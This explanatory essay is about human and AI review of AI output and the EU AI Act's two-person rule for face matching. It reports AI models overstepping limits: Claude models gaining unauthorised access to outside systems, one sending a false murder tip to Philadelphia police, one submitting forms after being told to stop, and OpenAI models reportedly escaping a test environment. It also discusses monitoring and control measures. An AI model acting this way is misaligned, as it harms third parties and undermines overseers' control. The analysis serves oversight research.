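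An agent's decision to submit its work is little evidence that the work is correct. In a set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak reports, one model submitted a solution every time, but only 44% of its solutions passed an outside check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) looked at 24 AI systems that carry out research. They found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random starting values or activity logs a reviewer would need to reproduce a run and confirm what the code had done.

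Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to think it was secure. The assistants were much weaker than today's, and the participants were writing code rather than reviewing an agent's finished work. The study is therefore a reason to doubt reviewers' confidence, but it doesn't measure how often they miss flaws.

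The number of changes to review could matter more than any of this. Jarmak notes that reviewers' time was scarce in large organisations even before agents arrived. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a day, one of which has a serious fault. A reviewer spends 15 minutes on each change and misses one serious fault in five, so one gets through about every five working days. Agents then raise the number of changes to 100 a day, with faults just as common. If the reviewer, who now has three minutes for each change, misses three serious faults in five, about three get through every working day.

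Three serious faults now get through review every day, 15 times as many as before. Even if the reviewer stayed as accurate with less time, five times as many would get through as before. To return to the original number at the faster pace, the agents could make a serious fault in only one change in 300, instead of one in 20. These figures are invented, but they show why a team can't judge an agent by its fault rate alone.

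A company can require a senior engineer to approve every change an agent makes. This makes a named person responsible for the check, but that engineer is just as short of time, and may lose skill at reading code if agents write nearly all of it. The engineer's rejection also has to stop the change. Jarmak calls a review with that power a gate, as distinct from an advisory review, after which a rejected change can still go ahead. The two can produce identical records as long as the reviewer approves everything.

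A reviewer's detection rate is hard to measure when defects are rare. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a representative sample of 100 contains only two defects. Missing one of them changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points, so a useful test would need planted defects.

Agreement between two reviewers can't replace such a test. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both reject five, and disagree about ten. They agree 90% of the time, but they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Of the 15 items that at least one grader rejects, both reject only five. Jarmak's examples concern automated graders, but the arithmetic is the same for people, and two reviewers who approve everything will always agree. Two reviewers' lists of errors can be used to estimate how many errors remain unfound, but only if the reviewers search separately.

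### Using one AI to check another

An obvious response to the volume is to have AI review the code too. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced acceptable repairs for 68% of those they found, according to Ghanem. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source code. Each task cost about $152 on average.

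This shows that AI can find many faults that people left behind, but not how well it would find faults left by a similar AI. Ghanem argues that models trained on much the same code are likely to have the same blind spots. In one analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, the models made broadly the same coding errors. In a classic experiment, 27 programs written independently by people also failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Two preprints from 2026 report many shared failures when the experiment was repeated with coding agents.

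Ghanem describes the effect with a formula:

share of work with an undetected flaw = (average flaw rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the builder's flaw rate and the checker's miss rate rise and fall together across tasks. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder introduces a flaw in 1% of easy tasks and 9% of hard ones, and the checker misses 10% of flaws in easy tasks and 50% in hard ones. The average flaw rate is 5% and the average miss rate is 30%, so if the two were independent, undetected flaws would remain in 1.5% of tasks. They actually remain in 0.1% of easy tasks and 4.5% of hard ones, or 2.3% overall. The covariance is the difference, 0.8 percentage points.

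In this example, the builder and checker don't influence each other, but both do worse on hard tasks. A team can measure the effect by planting flaws that the builder didn't write and comparing the checker's miss rate on the builder's flaws with its miss rate on the planted ones. Here the checker would miss 46% of the builder's flaws (2.3 out of 5) but 30% of planted flaws spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. The first rate is about 1.5 times the second, and a ratio of 1 would mean independence.

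Verification standards usually define an independent checker as one with separate staff, management and funding. Ghanem points out that two companies could meet that definition while using the same AI model. Buying the checker from another vendor helps, but vendors train their models on overlapping public code. Conventional analysis software and mathematical proofs offer more independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. Ghanem presents the broader claim, that AI builders, defenders and testers will fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly across all three.

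### What tests and proofs can settle

An automated test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, and it can run again after every change. Tests are good at finding crashes, wrong results and slow code, but passing them does not guarantee that the program handles untested inputs correctly.

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Somebody states a property the program should have, and software called a proof assistant checks each step of a proof that the program has it. Ding and colleagues describe these tools as sound and deterministic, meaning that they accept only valid proofs and always give the same verdict. Nobody has to read a proof to know that it is valid, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

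Somebody still has to read the property being proved. If a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program's output is always in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The property must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Such omissions are harder to spot in software that moves money or controls a machine. Citibank's loan software worked as its manual described, so a proof that it followed the manual would not have stopped the Revlon payment.

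A proof also applies only to the code that somebody checked. A proof that the code in XZ's repository unpacks every file correctly could have been valid even while distributions were building a library with a backdoor. Ordinary compression tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor either, because the library still compressed files properly.

Ghanem leaves three jobs to people: deciding what the software is required to do, being accountable for it, and stopping it when every automatic check may have failed. The first is the most relevant to code review. Ding and colleagues rank human judgement well below proofs, tests and physical experiments as evidence that a result is right, so it makes sense to save reviewers' time for questions those methods can't answer. Reviewers who no longer have to look for crashes can spend longer on whether the change should exist and what it could damage.

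### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

AI agents also act directly on other people's systems, so there may be no finished work for anyone to approve. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites and computers during tests. It found some of these actions only several months after they happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
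|---|---|
| January | A Claude model gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a security test |
| 18 July | Another Claude model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing records of its security tests |
| 30 July | It discloses three cases of unauthorised access |
| August | It discovers the January case |
| 28 September | It discovers the false tip |
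| 7 October | It tells the police |
| 9 October | It publishes a report on the tip and other unintended actions |

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review started. The review was a designed check, with people assigned to it and something definite to look for. But it was not scheduled, and without OpenAI's disclosure it might have started much later.

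It was also incomplete. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff noticed these only while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the January case among them. In all four cases of unauthorised access, the model's instructions had wrongly described the test as a simulation with no internet connection.

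Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 working years to review them. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four cases are a small test. A search that missed half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16. Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models, the arrangement Ghanem warns about.

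The police tip was a less serious case. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the form for tips and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as the model making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

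According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. A better instruction might have prevented the tip, but would not have been a dependable barrier. In a different test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form and submitted it anyway, several times, because it expected another confirmation page. More generally, Jarmak notes that a warning in an agent's instructions doesn't remove its ability to do what the warning prohibits.

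The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Officials didn't explain why, and it is unclear whether the filter would have stopped a more detailed tip. The filter didn't alert anyone. The police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, so most of the delay occurred because nobody had looked at the transcript. The July review had focused on cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic only later extended it to tests that used live websites, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia.

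### From reading transcripts to blocking actions

In August, before it knew about the tip, Anthropic had introduced a check that works while a test is running. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent harm that a transcript review would only reveal afterwards. It also gives the person one suspicious case to judge instead of millions of ordinary ones. But the check as described might not have stopped the tip, because the model that sent it was supposed to be using the web.

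After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the automated process that had produced it and added another validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught this kind of behaviour. It also dropped some public tests, moved others offline, and began fixing or removing training tasks that encourage models to get around restrictions.

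The cut-off is the strongest of these measures for as long as it lasts, because a model can't send a form to a website it can't reach. The evidence for the monitoring is weaker. Search Engine Journal reports that the new measures blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. A better test would plant kinds of actions that the monitoring's designers hadn't seen. The measures were also active in most, but not all, evaluations and internal uses of Anthropic's most advanced models.

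Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day of Anthropic's report, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents. A company can only report what it has found, so in the Philadelphia case this rule could have shortened the nine days after discovery but not the 72 days before it.

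## European law: two people must confirm a biometric match

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. This requirement starts in December 2027, and the Act allows exemptions for police and border authorities.

Remote biometric identification means identifying people by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database, usually at a distance and without their participation. It does not include passport gates that only confirm that a traveller is the person named in the passport.

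### How a resemblance becomes an arrest

Police use face recognition in two main ways. A live system compares passers-by with a watch list and alerts officers to possible matches. A search after a crime compares an image of an unknown suspect with stored photos and returns the most similar ones. If the suspect isn't in the database, even the most similar photo shows an innocent person.

A published error rate can be tiny even when a much larger share of alerts are wrong. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* describes a 2026 trial in Western Australia in which a live system scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The police reported incorrect alerts as 0.0009% of faces scanned. About one alert in 26 was wrong, and this rate is more relevant to an officer deciding whether to stop someone, because the officer already has an alert.

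Later evidence may fail to correct a false match. In Jacksonville, Florida, software rated Jalil Richardson an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he had been at work. The only other investigative step anyone identified was a photo line-up shown to the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges.

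The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which is suing over a similar arrest nearby, argues that a line-up is a poor test of a face match. The software picks someone who looks like the culprit, and the police then add photos of people who look like that candidate. An innocent candidate is therefore likely to resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up does. The ACLU has identified at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of bad matches, but nobody knows how many others there are.

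### What the detective in Fargo confirmed

In spring 2025 a woman used fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the cards through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos taken from the internet. The tool matched the photo to Angela Lipps, who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026) reports that West Fargo police did not have enough evidence to charge anyone but shared the result with Fargo police.

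A Fargo detective then compared the banks' surveillance video with Lipps's social-media and driver's licence photos (Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026)). A judge signed a warrant, and officers arrested Lipps on 14 July. She was in custody until Christmas Eve, when the case was dismissed because bank records placed her in Tennessee. Part of her detention in Tennessee also involved an unrelated probation matter, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

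| Question | Who examined it before the arrest |
|---|---|
| Does the photo on the fake card look like Lipps? | West Fargo's software |
| Does the software match the surveillance images to Lipps? | Nobody, though Fargo detectives assumed it had |
| Does the woman in the surveillance video look like Lipps? | A Fargo detective, by eye |
| Was Lipps in North Dakota at the time? | Nobody, according to her lawsuit |

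The detective judged how similar two faces were, the same kind of test that had produced Lipps's name. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, told Sottile that investigators had also taken steps that did not rely on AI, but it is unclear what else tied Lipps to the crimes.

The software may have been right that the card showed Lipps. Zibolski pointed out that the photo on a fake card need not show the person using it (FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*). Two careful people could therefore have correctly confirmed the match, and the arrest would still have been wrong.

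The lawsuit also claims that a West Fargo investigator looked at the same lead and declined to seek a warrant. If so, the investigator had judged the evidence too weak but had no say over what Fargo did with it.

Fargo has since issued a temporary directive that allows only the criminal investigation division to use face recognition and only state or federal bodies to run the search. A unit commander must approve each case beforehand and track submissions (Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review*, 2026). Approval before a search can't verify its result. The department's policy manual has a more useful check, which requires an investigator to review the case with a supervisor before it goes to a prosecutor and to have independent evidence to support the match (Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use*).

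A federal judge in Kentucky took a similar position in November 2026. The judge let a wrongful-arrest suit against a detective proceed, ruling that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). Corroboration means other evidence, such as a bank record, so a second person's opinion of the same two photos would not count.

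### What Article 14 requires, and when

The two-person rule is the last paragraph of Article 14, which covers human oversight of all "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

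The people overseeing the system must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, given that training has worked poorly against the bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the competence, training and authority to do so.

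The exception covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only if EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies to exempt systems.

Police searching for a suspect after a crime also have separate duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must record each use of the system in the police file, and may not base a decision that harms someone legally solely on its output. They normally need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours. But they don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception could cover a search like the one that produced Lipps's name.

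None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready (Council of the EU, 2026).

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification first sold or used from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Earlier system whose design changes significantly after that date | When the design changes |
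| Earlier system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Earlier system in private use, with no significant change in design | No date |

The last row could matter for a long time because a company can keep selling new units of a model that was on the market before the deadline, as long as the design stays the same. A shopping centre could therefore install such a system in 2029 without having to follow the two-person rule.

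### The rule against the working test

The seven conditions for a structural check show which parts of the rule are firm.

| Condition | What the two-person rule provides |
|---|---|
| Duty | At least two people must verify each match |
| Trigger | They must do so before any action or decision based on it |
| Criterion | None for deciding that two images show the same person |
| Authority | Both need it, and nobody may act without both confirmations |
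| Own evidence | The checks must be separate, but the rule does not specify what each person sees |
| Record | Automatic logs of the two checks could be enough |
| Measurement | None required for the two people's error rate |

The provision for a record comes from Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The recital also allows both people to work for the same organisation, and one of them to be the system's operator. Such a record could show that two people clicked "confirm", but not how carefully either of them checked the match.

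The word "separately" in Article 14 should at least rule out a joint decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes between sequential and parallel checks. In a sequential check, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In a parallel check, neither knows what the other decided, as in an independent double check of a drug. The article's wording fits a parallel check better but doesn't clearly exclude a sequential one.

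Neither version makes the two people independent of the machine, since both know that the software has already suggested a match. If they see only the two images that it compared, any fault in those images can mislead both of them. In the Fargo case, both would have needed to know that one image came from a fake card to judge the match properly.

The rule has no provision for disagreement. If one person refuses to confirm, the organisation has only one confirmation and can't act. But "at least two" does not clearly prevent it from asking more people until it has two confirmations.

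### How well people match faces

Most people are good at recognising friends in photos but overestimate how well they recognise strangers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues had Australian passport officers compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. On other tests they did no better than students or the general public. Accuracy varied greatly between officers, but length of experience did not explain the differences.

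Checking a computer's suggestions is harder because the software has already picked out lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues showed participants lists of candidates from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily again did no better than students, but trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. "Necessary competence" would therefore mean much more if it required a good score on a face-matching test instead of time in the job.

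The machine's answer also affects the person checking it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some were first told that a computer or another person had decided the faces did or didn't match. This changed how similar a pair had to look before they called it a match, but it didn't make them worse at telling matching pairs from different ones. The effect was about the same whether they thought the decision came from a computer or a person. Hiding the first officer's answer from the second would remove one such influence, but the machine's answer would still affect the second officer.

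Adding a second person may also lead both people to make less effort. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the psychologist Dietlind Cymek found that people checked an automatic system less often when a partner was monitoring it too. The early-career nurses likewise checked drugs less well when they were the first of two checkers. Neither study involved faces, but an officer who knows that a colleague will also look at a match has the same reason to check less carefully.

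The 14% figure gives a rough idea of what the rule might achieve. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and each person would wrongly confirm 14% of them.

| Arrangement | False matches confirmed |
|---|---|
| One person | 140 |
| Two people, failing independently | 20 |
| Two people, with THERP's high dependence | 80 |
| Two people, with a third deciding when they disagree, all independent | 53 |

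The tie-breaker nearly triples the number of innocent people whose matches are confirmed, compared with stopping at the first refusal. The real figures would probably be worse in every row, because the passport officers weren't shown lookalikes chosen by software.

Separate judgements can still be valuable. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) combined the ratings of people and software that had judged the same pairs of faces separately. One forensic examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners together. A police force with one good examiner might therefore gain more by recording that person's judgement before showing them the software's score than by adding a second ordinary officer.

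### Green's objection, and the regulators' reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do the job these policies give them, which is to notice when an algorithm is wrong and override it. The evidence suggests they do this poorly. He also argued that such policies can do harm, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public reviews and approves the plan.

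*A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) makes much the same criticism of Article 14, arguing that it assumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the people assigned to monitor, interpret and stop these systems.

The European Data Protection Supervisor accepts much of this in its guidance. It warns that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful results, and that human oversight cannot excuse a defective system. In one experiment it cites, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system. Those who received advice were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. In Poland, employment advisers had formal power to override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

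The guidance specifies the conditions under which oversight can work. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Outside auditors should examine whether people rely on the system uncritically. An audit of a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is a reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the officers were careless, since careful officers would agree just as often with a tool that was right 95% of the time.

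The UK's data protection regulator has turned similar ideas into audit criteria in ICO's *Human review*. Organisations should give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough independence to challenge decisions, log every override with the reason, and have a way to re-review decisions if one reviewer proves unreliable. They should also set target accuracy rates and an error tolerance for the AI system's output, but the criteria set no equivalent target for the reviewer. The most direct test of reviewers is "mystery shopping", in which they receive deliberately misleading information, but the regulator lists it only as an option.

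Green's claim that people cannot do the job is too broad for face matching, where trained examiners clearly outperform ordinary staff. But the regulators' conditions mostly cover what a reviewer receives, such as time, training and authority. An organisation could meet them all and still have two people who confirm one false match in ten. The evidence Green demands beforehand would reveal this. That demand is compatible with the regulators' approach, and the European guidance itself calls for oversight to be designed using evidence.

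That evidence would be fairly easy to collect for the two-person rule. An organisation could use its own software to pick known false matches that are close lookalikes, and mix them into the pairs its staff verify. To be reasonably confident that two people together confirm fewer than 2% of false matches, the organisation would need to see them reject about 150 in a row.
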